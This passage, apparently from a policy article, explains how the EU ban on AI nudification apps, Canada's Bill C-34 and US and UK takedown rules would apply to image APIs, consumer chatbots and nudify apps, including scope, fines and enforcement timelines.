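It is also unclear how the ban treats a bare API. A provider could argue that it supplies only a model and that the developer builds the system. OpenAI would struggle to make that argument, because its image API filters requests and returns finished pictures. The official interpretation isn't final, since the European Commission is accepting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

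According to the explanatory notes, the ban doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly undressed adults if their intimate parts aren't visible. Many of the bikini pictures people made with Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini would therefore probably fall outside it, although other laws may apply. White Circle's nude pictures of invented women would also fall outside it, because they show no identifiable person.

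Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky points out that for small companies the limit is the lower of the two. A nudify business with a turnover of €1 million would face at most €70,000, so losing access to customers may hurt it more. The Commission has already asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop these apps from spreading.

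### Canada's bill and the removal rules

Canada's Bill C-34 comes closest to the view that only the consumer app matters, because its duties cover consumer chatbots. Companies would have to reduce the risk of their chatbots behaving harmfully and publish safety plans, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C 34 the Safe Social Media Act* (2026). Penalties could reach $20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026).

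Under the bill's definition, a chatbot service must be a publicly accessible website or application with a conversational interface that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, arcanistzed thinks this covers ChatGPT and Gemini but doesn't clearly cover AI toys. An API used only by programs would probably not meet the definition, though a companion app built on it might. A nudify app with an upload button and no conversation probably wouldn't either, unless the government brings it in under another part of the bill.

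C-34 isn't law yet. On 5 December 2026 it was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Enforcement is further away. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition MP who told Parliament that the government estimates the new regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules and guidance.

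The United States and the United Kingdom also have rules that apply after someone shares a picture. Platforms there have 48 hours to remove AI-generated intimate images made without consent, according to Shultz and colleagues, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. Someone who asks a platform to take down a fake nude under these rules doesn't have to find out whether it came from an app, an API or a personal computer.
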